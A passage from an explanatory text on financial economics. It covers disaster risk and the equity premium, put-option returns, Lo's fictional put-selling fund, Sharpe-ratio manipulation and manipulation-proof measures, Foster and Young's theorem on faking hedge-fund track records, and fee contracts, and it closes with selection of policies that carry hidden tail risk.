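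There is also evidence of mispricing. Caballero and Doyle (2012), in *Carry Trade and Systemic Risk*, found that carry returns move closely with those from selling futures on the VIX, an index of the volatility that US share options imply. Selling the futures paid at least as well as the carry trade for the same exposure to market-wide risk. By that comparison, the carry trade's returns are not unusually high, but the currency options that insure it are strangely cheap. Jurek agrees that a carry trader who insured with options on US shares would be left with roughly nothing, while one who used currency options kept most of the gain. But Jurek also found that currency options were not cheap compared with actual currency movements. For 33 of the 45 pairs, they implied significantly more variance than later occurred, so the anomaly may instead be that insurance on shares is expensive.

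### Shares

From 1889 to 1978, US shares returned about 7% a year after inflation, while safe short-term debt returned less than 1%. In 1985 the economists Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott showed that a standard model in which people dislike risk to a plausible degree could explain at most 0.35 percentage points of this gap, a problem known as the *equity premium puzzle*.

Thomas Rietz suggested in 1988 that shares had earned high returns because investors feared an economic crash far worse than any in the American data. Mehra and Prescott replied that his explanation needed, for example, a 1% chance each year that consumption would fall by a quarter, and investors with a very strong dislike of risk. US consumption had fallen by at most 8.8% in any year of the previous century. They also argued that changes in such fears should move interest rates, for instance as the danger of nuclear war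 rose and fell, but they saw no sign of this.

Robert Barro revived the idea in 2006 by looking for the missing disasters in other countries, much as Bekaert and colleagues had done for interest rates. In a sample of 35 countries, he counted 60 times in the twentieth century when output per head fell by 15% or more, a probability of 1.7% a year for each country. The falls averaged 29%, and the largest, in the Second World War, was 64%.

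In a simple version of Barro's model, shares fall in proportion to the economy and disasters add this much to their expected return:

extra return = p × average of *b* × [(1 − *b*)^(−γ) − 1]

Here *p* is the yearly chance of a disaster, *b* is the fraction of output lost, and γ measures how strongly people dislike risk. With γ at 4 and every disaster at the average size of 29%, the extra return is only about 1.4 percentage points a year. But a fall of 64% adds 44 times as much as a fall of 29%, so a few wartime collapses account for most of the extra return. A sample without disasters overstates the return by a further *p* × *b*, or about half a point. In this account, the extra return to US shareholders was mostly compensation for risk, and the luck of a quiet century added comparatively little.

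The same formula makes the currency results harder to accept. With γ at 4, a dollar is worth 93 times its normal value only if consumption has fallen by 68%, a larger fall than any on Barro's list. Even the ratio of 12 requires a fall of 46%.

The economic declines Barro studied often took several years, but his model treats each one as instantaneous. Nakamura and colleagues allowed disasters to unfold gradually and found that countries later regained about half of the lost consumption. Their model still produces a sizeable equity premium, but a much smaller one than the simpler models do.

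Christian Julliard and Anisha Ghosh asked in a 2012 paper whether rare events can explain the equity premium puzzle, and answered "probably not". They estimated the probabilities of good and bad years from the data, allowing them to differ from how often such years occurred in the sample, but the standard model still required investors to dislike risk to an implausible degree. They also found that if disasters were as likely as the explanation requires, a premium as puzzling as the actual one would be very unlikely to arise. The explanation also made it harder to account for why some shares earn more than others, since nearly all shares do badly in a disaster. Their data go back to 1890 but cover only the United States, so someone who accepts Barro's use of other countries' wars can partly answer their objections.

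### Selling puts on the share market

From February 1987 to April 2009, Burnside and colleagues' share portfolio earned 6.87% a year above the interest on Treasury bills. When insured with at-the-money puts, it lost 4.79% a year. The puts therefore cost 11.66 percentage points a year more than they paid out, over a period that includes the crashes of October 1987 and October 2008. The equivalent net cost for currencies was 1.38 points.

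Part of that is unsurprising, because the buyer of a put is betting against an investment that usually rises. Joshua Coval and Tyler Shumway removed this effect in 2001 by combining puts and calls with the same strike price, in proportions that cancelled exposure to the market's direction. Buyers of the combination still lost about 3% a week, which suggests that sellers earn something for bearing the risk of volatility or crashes.

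Mark Broadie, Mikhail Chernov and Michael Johannes reported in 2009 that buyers of 6% out-of-the-money puts on S&P 500 futures lost an average of 57% a month from August 1987 to June 2005. Earlier researchers had taken such losses as proof that options were mispriced. Broadie and colleagues simulated many histories of the same length, using standard models in which every option is correctly priced, and found that average losses this large were not rare enough to rule the models out.

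Suppose a put pays 20 times its price in one month out of 20 and nothing otherwise, so its true average return is zero. Over 215 months, the length of Broadie and colleagues' sample, the measured average has a standard error of about 30 percentage points, so the observed loss of 57% a month is less than two standard errors from zero. Real puts should have a negative average return, which makes the loss even less surprising. Combinations of puts and calls have steadier returns and so allow a sharper test, which the simplest models failed. Either a premium for the risk of sudden jumps or investors' uncertainty about the models' true parameters was enough to explain the returns.

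Some investors who sell puts also can't earn the average return. Sellers have to deposit *margin*, money that guarantees they can pay, and the exchange or broker demands more of it as the market falls. Pedro Santa-Clara and Alessio Saretto showed in 2009 that margin requirements limit how many puts an investor can sell and force some sellers to close their positions at a loss. A seller forced out in a crash takes the loss and misses the high premiums that follow. The average calculated from past prices includes those premiums, as if the seller had stayed in the market.

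## How selling insurance against disasters improves performance scores

In *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*, Lo (2001) invented a fictional hedge fund, Capital Decimation Partners, to show how badly a record of returns can mislead investors. Hedge funds are private investment funds that may borrow, trade options and bet on falling prices with few restrictions, and most keep their methods secret. The fictional fund's strategy is simply to sell puts on the S&P 500 share index. Lo calculated its returns from actual market prices for January 1992 to December 1999.

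### Capital Decimation Partners

Each month, on the day options expire, the fund sells puts with a strike price about 7% below the index and at most three months to run. It starts with $10 million and sells as many as its margin allows. For each put, the exchange requires margin of 15% of the index's value, minus the price of the put and the gap between the index and the strike price. This equals the seller's loss, after keeping the premium, if the index had fallen 15% by the time the put expired. Lo assumed that the fund must also hold 66 cents for every dollar of margin, so $10 million supports about $6 million of margin.

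On 20 December 1991 the index stood at 387.04. The fund sold 2,300 put contracts with a strike price of 360, expiring in March, and collected $1.06 million. In return it insured $82.8 million of shares, more than eight times its capital. If it had held these puts until they expired, the results would have been as follows.

| Fall in the index by March | Gain or loss on $10 million |
|---|---|
| None, or up to 5% | +$1.1 million |
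| 10% | −$1.6 million |
| 15% | −$6.1 million |
| 20% | −$10.5 million |

A fall of about 19% in the S&P 500 would have wiped out the fund's capital, and the index had fallen by about 20% in a single day in October 1987. Rising margin requirements could also force the fund to close its position before expiry. This happened on a small scale in October 1992, when the index fell by 2.6% and the margin on the fund's puts rose from $8.3 million to $10.2 million. The fund couldn't support that much margin, so it had to cut the position by a fifth at a loss.

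In those eight years, no set of puts expired with the index 19% below its level at the time of sale, and the fund did extremely well.

| January 1992 to December 1999 | Capital Decimation Partners | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly return | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| Standard deviation of monthly returns | 5.8% | 3.6% |
| Worst month | −18.3% | −8.9% |
| Losing months, out of 96 | 6 | 36 |
| Sharpe ratio (annual) | 1.94 | 0.98 |
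| Final value of $1 invested | $27.21 | $3.67 |

A reader of the economics blog Econbrowser found that the 1992 accounts include some of the profit on the first puts twice. Correcting the errors lowers that year's return from 46.9% to about 39%, which makes little difference to the comparison.

An investor who received only monthly returns would have seen two losing months in the first 79, the worse of them down 2.8%. In August and September 1998, Russia's default upset markets everywhere and the fund lost 32%. It made up the whole loss in the next two months and finished the year 87% ahead. Many investors would have taken this as proof that the fund could survive a crisis. Even Value at Risk would have been reassuring, since the fund lost more than about 3% in only 5% of months, while the equivalent threshold for the index was more than 5%.

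The fund reinvests its gains, so its positions grow with its capital, and a large enough fall would wipe out anyone who stayed, however much the fund had earned before. Econbrowser therefore puts the fund's guaranteed long-run return at −100%.

Anyone who inspected this fund's positions would see that it only sold puts. The risk is much harder to spot in Lo's second invented fund, Capital Decimation Partners II, because it owns no options. A trader can reproduce the gains and losses of a put seller by borrowing money to hold shares, buying more as the price falls and selling as it rises. This earns a little whenever the price dips and recovers, and loses heavily if it keeps falling. In one of the fund's 500 securities, the price drops from $40.25 to $36.50 in a week and the holding rises from 5,850 shares to 33,013. Four weeks later the price is back near $40 and the holding is down to 5,843.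 An investor who read these weekly reports would probably think the manager was good at buying at low prices. Inspecting positions, which the first section treated as a reliable way to uncover hidden exposure, therefore works only if the inspector also calculates how the trading rule would perform in a crash.

### The payoff with the highest Sharpe ratio

Lo's fund is a single example and may not be typical. In *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios*, Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2002) worked out which payoff has the highest possible Sharpe ratio for a manager who has no forecasting skill but can trade any option on an index.

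Their answer depends on how the price of insurance compares with the true odds of a disaster. The future could turn out to be any of several states, such as a crash, an ordinary year or a boom. Each state has a true probability *p* and a *risk-neutral probability* *q*, which is today's price of a contract that pays $1 in that state and nothing otherwise, adjusted for interest. If investors fear crashes, a contract that pays $1 in a crash may cost 10 cents when the chance of a crash is only 5%. Then *q* is 10%, *p* is 5%, and *q*/*p* is 2.

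The payoff with the highest Sharpe ratio, measured as a return above the safe interest rate, is

return in a state = m + k(1 − q/p)

where *m* is the average return the manager aims for and *k* is a positive constant. To find *k*, add up q²/p over all the states, subtract 1, and divide *m* by the result. That same result is also the square of the highest possible Sharpe ratio.

The formula makes the return fall in a straight line as *q*/*p* rises. When insurance against a state costs more than the state's odds justify, the manager sells it and accepts a loss if that state occurs. In states where *q*/*p* is below 1, usually good times, the manager's return is above average by at most *k*, because *q*/*p* can't be negative. Losses have no similar limit because *q*/*p* has no upper bound.

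In an example with three states, the index loses 30% in a crash, breaks even in an ordinary year and gains 20% in a boom, all measured relative to the safe interest rate. The other payoff comes from the formula, with *k* set to 40% so that its average return matches the index's 2.5%.

| State | p | q | q/p | Index | Highest-Sharpe payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 5% | 10% | 2 | −30% | −37.5% |
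| Ordinary year | 75% | 75% | 1 | 0% | +2.5% |
| Boom | 20% | 15% | 0.75 | +20% | +12.5% |
| Average return | | | | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Sharpe ratio | | | | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Sharpe ratio if no crash occurs | | | | 0.52 | 1.13 |

The manager gives up part of the gains in boom years and takes larger losses in a crash in exchange for a small, regular gain in ordinary years. This raises the ratio by 9% when crashes are included at their true frequency, and more than doubles it in a sample without a crash.

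Giving up unusually large gains helps the Sharpe ratio because the standard deviation counts them as risk. Goetzmann and colleagues illustrated this with an imaginary analyst who knows in advance which shares in each industry will outperform. From 1981 to 1999, buying the better half and betting against the worse half would have gained between 46% and 101% every year, with a Sharpe ratio of 4.26. Leaving out the best year, 1999, would raise the ratio to about 5.

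A manager can get close to the highest possible Sharpe ratio by selling just one or two types of option, without needing a separate contract for every possible market outcome. In one calculation, shares return 10 percentage points a year more than safe debt, with a standard deviation of about 15%, and the index has a Sharpe ratio of 0.631. The highest ratio any payoff can reach is 0.748. Selling one type of call option raises the ratio to 0.731, and selling one type of call and one type of put raises it to 0.743. To reach 0.743, the fund sells 0.77 calls with a strike price 12% above the index's starting level and 2.58 puts with a strike price 12% below it for each unit of the index it holds. If the index fell by 30%, this fund would lose 76%, before counting the premiums it received.

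These improvements of up to 19% are for annual returns. With monthly returns, the same manager could raise the ratio by only 1.4%. Capital Decimation Partners reported monthly and had twice the ratio of the index, so most of its advantage must have another source. Goetzmann and colleagues assumed that puts sell at the prices given by the standard option formula and that crashes occur as often as the model implies. Actual puts have been more expensive, as the previous section described, and Lo's eight years contained no crash large enough to ruin the fund. His record isn't enough to determine how much the higher put prices and the lack of such a crash each contributed.

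Goetzmann and colleagues suspected that the second effect is common, because a strategy with a high Sharpe ratio tends to make modest profits most of the time and crash occasionally. They conjectured that peso problems may be found throughout any part of the investment industry that rewards high ratios, but they did not test this. They did cite one real fund, Integral Investment Management, that had boasted of its Sharpe ratio and had apparently sold far out-of-the-money puts.

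### Merger arbitrage and other hedge fund strategies

The best evidence on a real strategy comes from merger arbitrage. When one company offers to buy another, the target's shares usually trade a little below the offer price because the deal may fall through. An arbitrageur buys the shares and collects the difference if the deal goes ahead, but usually loses much more if it fails.

Mitchell and Pulvino (2001), in *Characteristics of Risk and Return in Risk Arbitrage*, reconstructed the returns from risk arbitrage on 4,750 merger deals between 1963 and 1998. After trading costs, the strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 0.57, compared with 0.40 for the share market. In most months its returns were almost unrelated to the market's. But in months when the market's return was more than 4 percentage points below the risk-free rate, the strategy lost about 0.5% for each further 1% fall in the market.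 Selling put options on the index produces the same pattern of returns.

Deals fail more often after the market has fallen. A 5% fall raised the chance of failure by a little over 2 percentage points. Each further 1% fall in the market cost investors 0.77% on cash offers, compared with 0.15% on share offers. A buyer who has promised a fixed sum may want to withdraw once the target is worth less, but when a buyer pays in shares, the value of the payment falls along with the target's.

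Mitchell and Pulvino then accounted for this risk by valuing the strategy as a mixture of safe debt and options. It still earned about 4% a year more than its risk justified, slightly above the 3.5% that an ordinary risk adjustment gives. The strategy was exposed to crashes, but that exposure didn't explain the profits. The lack of a disaster in the data is also a less convincing explanation here than for Lo's fund, because the 36 years include the long market fall of 1973 and 1974 and the crash of 1987.

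Lo found similar asymmetries in indexes of hedge fund returns from January 1996 to November 1999. Funds that bought shares in emerging markets gained 0.16% for each 1% rise in the S&P 500 but lost 1.49% for each 1% fall. Funds that traded on mergers, bankruptcies and similar events gained about nothing for each 1% rise and lost 0.43% for each 1% fall. Some styles had no such pattern, and "macro" funds, which bet on economic trends, were more sensitive to rises than to falls. Because the data cover only 47 months, the estimates for falling markets probably depend heavily on the summer of 1998.

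Agarwal and Naik (2004), in *Risks and Portfolio Decisions Involving Hedge Funds*, found that many share-based strategies have payoffs resembling a sold put on the market index. Funds with such payoffs score well on *alpha*, which is a fund's return minus the return its market exposure would predict. In *Gamma Trading Skills in Hedge Funds* (2018), funds with payoffs like a sold put had an average alpha of 0.60% to 0.95% a month, while funds with the opposite shape had a negative average alpha. Part of that gap is an artefact of the statistical method, which raises a fund's alpha when it estimates that the fund loses money from large market movements.

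Managers may not have chosen this shape of returns to improve their scores. Lo said that unscrupulous managers sell puts far out of the money to build a record quickly. But a merger arbitrageur has the same exposure without trading options, because buyers back out of deals when markets fall. Goetzmann and colleagues cite research suggesting that the shares of small companies also behave as if their owners had sold puts, though nobody designed those shares to improve a performance ratio. An evaluator who wants to know how much a fund could lose needs to know the shape of its returns, whatever the manager intended.

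### A manipulation-proof measure

Managers can also raise a Sharpe ratio without options. According to Goetzmann and colleagues, a manager who starts with a loss should borrow heavily for the rest of the evaluation period, while one who starts with an exceptional gain should take less risk afterwards. *Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data* (Rácz, 2019) describes another trick, return smoothing, in which managers of rarely traded assets spread their reported losses over several periods.

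In *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures* (2007), the same four economists looked for a score that none of these methods could manipulate. According to Rácz, the measure must give each fund a single number, which may depend on percentage returns but not on the fund's size. A manager must be able to raise the expected score by departing from the benchmark (such as a market index) if, and only if, the manager has special information. The measure must also be consistent with standard theories of how markets set prices.

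A score that meets these requirements must rise with every return, and a loss must lower it by more than an equal gain would raise it. Each period must count separately, so that a manager has no reason to change course after good or bad luck. The resulting formula is

score = 1/((1 − ρ)Δt) × ln(average of [(1 + r)/(1 + f)]^(1 − ρ))

Here *r* is the fund's return in a period, *f* is the safe interest rate, Δt is the length of the period in years, and ρ measures dislike of risk. The score is the yearly return above the safe rate that an investor would accept in place of the fund's actual returns. It falls as the average in the formula rises. With ρ at 3, the value the rating firm Morningstar uses in a similar measure, a period adds about 1 to the sum being averaged if the fund's value is unchanged, about 4 if the fund loses half its value, and about 100 if it loses 90%.

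In the three-state example, the measure corrects the Sharpe ratio's mistake. When crashes occur at their true frequency, the index scores 0.46% a year and the highest-Sharpe payoff only 0.01%. But when the sample contains no crash, the index scores 3.3% and the other payoff 4.3%, so the more dangerous payoff again ranks higher.

The formula averages only the returns a fund has had. Its protection against manipulation applies to the expected score, which covers every possible history, including those with a disaster. An evaluator has only one history, and if it contains no disaster, no value of ρ will add one. On Lo's monthly figures, with ρ at 3 and a safe rate of about 0.4% a month, Capital Decimation Partners scores roughly 32% a year and the S&P 500 roughly 10%. Adding one month with a 50% loss to the fund's record would lower its score to about 13%. A 90% loss would make the score deeply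 negative, but only after investors had lost most of their money.

Moderate tail risk has little effect on the score even when it appears in the data. In *Manipulation-Proof Performance Measure and the Cost of Tail Risk*, Maillard (2017) calculated the penalty for negative skewness, a tilt towards large losses. The simulated return distributions had a monthly standard deviation of 6%, close to that of Lo's fund. One unit of negative skewness increased the deduction for risk by only about 3%, or roughly 0.2 percentage points of return a year.

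Stephen Brown and colleagues turned the measure into a test for suspicious records, which they called the *doubt ratio*. It is roughly twice the average return above the safe rate, divided by the variance, plus 1. A very high value means that the returns are too smooth for the profit they bring, so the test can catch a manager who smooths returns. Rácz reports that 34 of 1,710 hedge funds had ratios above 150, and that other statistical tests also flagged 27 of those. Lo's fund, Capital Decimation Partners, would have passed the test, because its returns vary a good deal from month to month and its doubt ratio is only about 20.

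Despite its limits, the measure shows that a score can at least be fair on average over all possible histories. Pay is a harder problem because, as Foster and Young (2010) showed in *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers*, it is difficult to design a fee contract that rewards skilled managers and screens out those who merely imitate them.

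## Why fees, penalties and clawbacks do not screen out hidden risk

Most hedge fund managers charge roughly "two and twenty", which is 2% of the money they manage each year plus 20% of any return above a benchmark. In *The Hedge Fund Game*, Foster and Young (2007) imagined a man named Oz who collects these fees without any investing skill.

### Oz's fund

Oz raises $100 million and promises to beat one-year government bonds, which pay 4%, by 10 percentage points a year. He picks an event with a 10% chance of happening by year-end, such as an unusually large rise in the share market, and sells *binary options* on it. Each option pays its buyer $1 million if the event occurs and nothing otherwise, so a fair price is $100,000. Oz sells 111 of them for $11.1 million and puts the whole $111.1 million into Treasury bills, which is enough to pay every buyer.

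There is a 90% chance that the event doesn't occur and the bills grow to $115.5 million, a return of 15.5%. Oz then takes his 2% fee and a fifth of the 11.5 percentage points earned above the benchmark, about $4.3 million in total, and the fund starts the next year 11.2% larger. There is a 10% chance that the event occurs, in which case the option buyers collect $111 million and the investors keep only about $4.5 million of interest.

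Oz has a 59% chance of getting through five years without a crash, in which case he collects about $27 million in fees. His expected fees, allowing for the chance of a crash, are more than $19 million. The investors' expected gain before fees is about 4% a year, the same as they could have earned on Treasury bills, and Oz's fees take nearly all of it.

In a newspaper version of the example, *Hedge Fund Wizards* (Foster and Young, 2007), the event could just as well be a hurricane hitting Florida. Oz also spends up to $1 million on computer terminals and people to sit at them, in case an investor visits. Lo's put-selling fund worked the same way, but Oz's fund is easier to analyse because he doesn't borrow and can always pay what he owes.

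### The theorem

Let *x* be the factor by which a fund beats its benchmark in a year, so that 1.10 means 10% better. Suppose a skilled manager can produce the series x1, x2 and so on up to xT. Foster and Young proved that a manager with no skill can reproduce the same series, whatever the benchmark does, with probability

1 / (x1 × x2 × … × xT)

The proof describes the trades. At the start of a year the fund is worth *w* and the target is *x*. The manager chooses an event with probability 1 − 1/x and sells *c* binary options on it, each paying 1, at the fair price of 1 − 1/x. To cover them all, the fund and the premiums together must equal *c*:

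w + (1 − 1/x)c = c, so c = xw

The manager now has *xw* to invest in the benchmark. With probability 1/x, the event doesn't occur and the fund beats the benchmark by exactly the target factor. Otherwise, the option buyers take everything. The manager repeats this every year with that year's target, and multiplying the yearly chances of survival gives the formula.

To beat the benchmark by 10% in a year, the manager needs to sell options on an event with a 9.1% chance of happening that year. A $100 million fund collects $10 million for options that would pay out $110 million if the event happened. The chance of doing this for five years without the event happening is (1/1.1)^5, or 62%. Oz's chance is slightly lower because his fund beats its benchmark by about 11%.

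| Yearly return above benchmark | Survives 5 years | Survives 10 years | Survives 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 91% | 82% |
| 3% | 86% | 74% | 55% |
| 5% | 78% | 61% | 38% |
| 10% | 62% | 39% | 15% |
| 20% | 40% | 16% | 3% |

A modest track record is very easy to fake, while 20 years at 20% a year would be fairly strong evidence of skill. More frequent reporting does not make faking harder. A manager who reports daily has to copy 365 tiny gains a year instead of one large one, but the chance of copying them all is the same.

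The theorem also applies to pay. If a skilled manager can expect to earn *M* under a contract for the series, the imitator can expect at least *M* divided by the same product. For 3% a year over ten years, that is 74% of *M*. The skilled manager also produces 34% more wealth, so the imitator's fees are at least as high relative to the wealth each produces.

These results assume that fees are never negative, that investors see only returns, and that the manager can sell options at fair value. Trading costs would lower the imitator's odds. But put options have often sold for more than they eventually paid out, and an imitator who sold overpriced options would do better than the theorem implies. If binary options are scarce, the imitator can get nearly the same effect by selling an ordinary call and buying another with a slightly higher strike price.

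### Changing the contract

Foster and Young separate two possible aims of a pay contract: giving managers the same interests as their investors, and attracting skilled managers while keeping out unskilled ones. Deferred pay, ownership stakes and penalties can help with the first, but Foster and Young found that they do little for the second.

Suppose the manager is paid only after ten years, receiving 20% of the fund's total gain above the benchmark. If the benchmark doubles in that time, an imitator with $100 million who fakes an extra 3% a year has a 74% chance of collecting $13.8 million, and the scheme costs almost nothing to set up.

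A *clawback* lets investors reclaim bonuses already paid if the fund later does badly. Clawbacks do not change the theorem's lower limit on the imitator's pay, because that limit is already calculated as if the imitator earns nothing if the fund ever crashes. If Oz had to return every dollar of fees after a crash, his expected five-year income would fall from over $19 million to about $16 million.

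Waiting longer before paying, or keeping the right to reclaim pay for longer, would catch more imitators. Over seven years, a disaster with a 10% chance each year has a 52% chance of occurring, but one with a 1% chance each year has only a 7% chance. Skilled managers would also have to wait longer for their pay to be secure. In *Only Time Will Tell*, Inderst and Opp analyse this trade-off in employment contracts generally. Delay gives the employer more information, but delayed pay is worth less to a worker who is impatient or wants a steady income.

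Investors could instead require managers to put their own money into the fund. If the skilled manager in the 10% example invests $10 million, it grows to $16.1 million over five years, leaving aside the benchmark's own return. An imitator who invests the same amount has a 62% chance of ending with $16.1 million and a 38% chance of ending with nothing, so the imitator loses nothing on average and still expects 62% of the skilled manager's fees. A manager may also be able to offset the stake by trading privately in the opposite direction.

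Investors can collect an outright penalty only if the manager deposits the money in advance. Lagziel and Lehrer (2016) give a simple example in *The Tried-Stone Scheme and a Million-Dollar Bet*. One manager earns 5% for certain. An imitator earns 5% with probability 1/1.05, or about 95%, and otherwise loses everything. Each receives a share of the final fund and forfeits a deposit if the fund loses money.

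In a $100 million fund with a 2% share, the skilled manager earns $2.1 million in fees but gives up the 5% that the deposit would have earned if invested privately. The imitator expects $2 million in fees and has a 4.8% chance of losing the deposit. Both break even when the deposit is $42 million, so both take the job if it is smaller and neither does if it is larger. The general proof uses the same reasoning. Tying up money costs a skilled manager the most because that manager could have earned the most with it, and this cost rises in exact proportion to the imitator's expected loss.

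This argument about deposits assumes that managers care only about their average gain. A cautious imitator might well refuse a 4.8% chance of losing $42 million, so large deposits could screen out some imitators, but would also exclude skilled managers who don't have $42 million. In the journal version of their work, Foster and Young conclude that no pay scheme can separate skilled from unskilled managers by their returns alone. They also conclude that deferred bonuses and clawbacks won't stop the gaming unless investors can also see managers' positions and strategies.

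### Contracts that might work

Lagziel and Lehrer get around the result by making managers compete. Their scheme pools the managers' deposits and redistributes them according to performance, so the money losers forfeit compensates winners for tying up their own. With suitable deposits, only the best managers choose to take part, even though the investor sees only one period's returns. The scheme fails if a manager can more than double the fund in one period, because a rival's deposit is then too small to make up for what the winner could have earned elsewhere. Lagziel and Lehrer consider this a weak restriction because investors can make the period as short as they like. But they warn that large deposits could have serious side effects, and they do not recommend adopting the scheme based on their analysis.

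Kou (2015) described another approach that combines a deposit with a right for investors to withdraw as soon as the fund's value falls to an agreed level. This protects investors only if losses come slowly enough for them to get out. Lagziel and Lehrer object that the approach assumes away the imitation strategies in Foster and Young's theorem, in which the fund can lose everything at once.

According to *First-Loss Capital*, by He, managers already bear the first losses in Chinese private equity and some newer American hedge funds, and in return charge a higher share of profits, for example 40%. BloombergQuint's *A Hedge Fund Offers to Share the Risk of Losses* describes a firm that absorbs its fund's losses up to 2% a year. In a fund like Oz's, that would cover $2 million of a loss of more than $95 million.

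Makarov and Plantin (2015), in *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling*, tried to remove the reason to gamble. In their model, investors judge a manager's skill from past returns and move their money accordingly. The manager can secretly make any trade with an average profit of zero. In a simplified version of the model, the best way to look skilled is to sell disaster insurance and add random noise to the premiums so that investors can't recognise the trade. Managers are more likely to gamble when they are impatient, when skill brings high profits for the risk taken, and when a skilled manager can handle much more money. "Fallen stars", managers who showed early promise and then disappointed, are especially likely to gamble.

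The proposed contract defers the manager's pay to dates that depend on cumulative performance. It relies on gambling affecting investors' beliefs only temporarily, since they eventually learn how skilled the manager is. The promised payment also changes over time so that the manager never has a better offer elsewhere and has no reason to renegotiate.

This doesn't contradict Foster and Young, because the contract doesn't have to keep unskilled managers out. In an earlier draft of *Rewarding Trading Skills Without Inducing Gambling*, keeping managers honest requires that pay not rise too steeply with reputation. Either highly skilled managers agree to leave some of their future gains to investors, or investors overpay managers who turn out to be unskilled. The contract also depends on how soon investors learn the truth, and if the disaster has a 1% chance each year, that may not happen within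 a manager's career.

Clawbacks did well in simulations in *Are fund managers incentivised to ignore stock market jumps?* (Chondrogiannis, Freeman and Vivian, 2023). The simulations used a model with sudden jumps, fitted to daily S&P 500 returns from 1980 to 2016. The simulated manager knows about the jumps but can choose a portfolio that ignores them and so holds more shares. Managers paid a one-sided bonus often preferred this riskier portfolio, especially if they expected to stay only a few years. This conflict with investors' interests largely disappeared when investors could reclaim past fees after very poor results. The paper recommends that regulators consider making such clawbacks compulsory.

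Their manager has far fewer opportunities than Oz and can only choose how to divide money between shares and a safe asset. The jumps are also common, at about 1.4 a year with an average fall of 2.9%, so even a short record would usually include some. The simulations therefore support clawbacks for restraining a manager whose trades are limited and whose losses come fairly often, but they don't test whether clawbacks deter someone who is hiding a rare disaster, or show what happened at funds or banks that adopted them after 2008. Chondrogiannis and colleagues also cite a theoretical result by Florian Hoffmann, Roman Inderst and Marcus Opp that rules letting banks cancel unpaid bonuses can improve managers' behaviour in some circumstances, if the regulator understands how the bank would otherwise design its pay.

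### Reputation as a substitute

Wanting a long career gives managers a reason to avoid disasters whatever their contract, but it may not be enough. In *Fake Alphas, Tail Risk and Reputation Traps*, Di Maggio (2015) modelled skilled managers and unskilled ones who can earn good returns only by working hard. Unskilled managers with middling reputations work to improve them. Those with excellent reputations exploit their status and work less, while those with poor reputations can't attract any money, so they can't recover.

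Concern for reputation can lead managers to sell more disaster insurance. If investors will withdraw from every fund in a crisis, a manager gains nothing from having been careful. Di Maggio also considered the opposite case, in which investors reward managers who were protected against the crash, as they rewarded John Paulson after the American housing crash. Managers may still prefer to sell insurance, because paying for protection lowers their returns and damages their reputation until the crash comes.

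In Di Maggio's model, the price of the insurance can make this worse. Traders on the other side worry that a manager with a high reputation knows more than they do, so the premium rises with reputation. The higher premium improves the manager's results, which raises the reputation further. The model is theoretical, so it shows that reputation can fail as a safeguard but doesn't measure how often it does.

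### What investors have paid

Even without deliberate gaming, hedge fund investors have paid far more in performance fees than their contracts suggest. Ben-David, Birru and Rossi (2020), in *The Performance of Hedge Fund Performance Fees*, estimated the fees and gross profits of nearly 6,000 funds from 1995 to 2016. The average contract set the performance fee at 19.0% of profits, but investors paid 49.6% of their total profits, or $113.3 billion out of $228.2 billion. After management fees were also deducted, they kept 36 cents of each dollar earned above the safe interest rate.

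The largest cause is that losses in one fund do not reduce the fees in another. If one fund gains $10 million and another loses $10 million, an investor who owns both has gained nothing but still owes the first manager $2 million. This alone raised the effective rate from 19.0% to 34.5%. In 2008 the funds lost $147.1 billion before fees, but investors still paid $4.4 billion in performance fees.

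Most contracts also have a *high-water mark*, so after a loss the manager earns no performance fee until the fund regains its previous peak. That should keep fees in line with profits over the long run, but only if investors and managers stay. Ben-David and colleagues found that after losses, investors tend to withdraw and managers are more likely to close their funds. Withdrawals added 8.4 percentage points to the effective fee and closures added 5.4. In Makarov and Plantin's theoretical model, a high-water mark prevents gambling if investors' money stays in the fund, but generally doesn't if they can move it in response to results.

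Ordinary ups and downs in returns would produce the same pattern of fees, so these figures aren't evidence that managers were hiding tail risk. But they show how much a manager can keep in fees on gains that later losses wipe out. Funds that lost money over their lifetimes collected slightly more of these unearned fees than profitable funds did.

### Seeing or limiting the positions

*The Not-So-Real-McCoy* (Foster and Young, 2008) argues that far greater transparency is the only solution. An earlier newspaper article by Foster and Young proposed that hedge funds register, report their returns regularly and tell investors how much they could lose, or else guarantee a limit on losses. Their theorem implies that regular reports of returns would not be enough. Disclosing possible losses would expose Oz immediately, but Foster and Young admit that it is extremely hard to design a risk measure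 that managers can't evade with derivatives. Foster told Knowledge at Wharton that skilled managers also have a reason to resist, because publishing their strategies would give away their ideas.

Investors can also restrict what a manager may trade. In *Portfolio Performance and Agency*, Dybvig and Farnsworth found that a good contract needs such restrictions, because an unrestricted manager can make trades that undo the fee's incentives. In *Delegated Asset Management, Investment Mandates, and Capital Immobility* (2008), He and Xiong argued that most institutions give managers narrow mandates, with exceptions for unusually talented ones, because assets with occasional large losses are tempting to managers.

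Performance pay does seem to go with good results in mutual funds, which must follow their stated strategies and regularly disclose their holdings. Ma, Tang and Gómez (2016), in *Portfolio Manager Compensation and Mutual Fund Performance*, found that managers with explicit performance pay had better subsequent results, especially when their pay depended on performance over a longer period. The pay may not have caused the results, since better firms may be more likely to offer such contracts, but the finding fits the view that performance pay is safer where investors can see what a manager owns.

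Without that information, skilled managers can't use their records to prove they are better than imitators. In a revised version of their paper, Foster and Young (2008) compared this to the used-car market, where buyers who can't recognise a bad car won't pay the full price of a good one, so owners of good cars stop selling. They warned that unskilled managers could drive out skilled ones in the same way.

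## Why selection and learning from short samples favour hidden risk

Oz and the other imitators in the previous section set out to fake a good record, but a dangerous policy can also win a competition where nobody intends to deceive. Suppose a firm compares the exposed policy from the first section, which has a 1% chance of losing 150 in each period and otherwise gains 1, with a safe policy that earns 0.5 every period. The safe policy is better by about 1 unit per period on average, and after 50 periods it has earned 25. By then the exposed policy has earned 50 if no disaster has occurred, and has lost at least 101 if one has. The chance of no disaster in 50 periods is 60.5%, so a firm that keeps whichever policy did better will usually keep the exposed one.

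### Competition among many policies

The odds are worse when several exposed policies compete. If ten of them compete with one safe policy and their disasters are independent, the chance that at least one has a clean record after 50 periods is 1 − 0.395^10, or about 99.99%. Extending the trial to 300 periods cuts a single exposed policy's chance of a clean record to 4.9%, but the chance that at least one has a clean record is still about 40% among ten such policies and 99% among 100.

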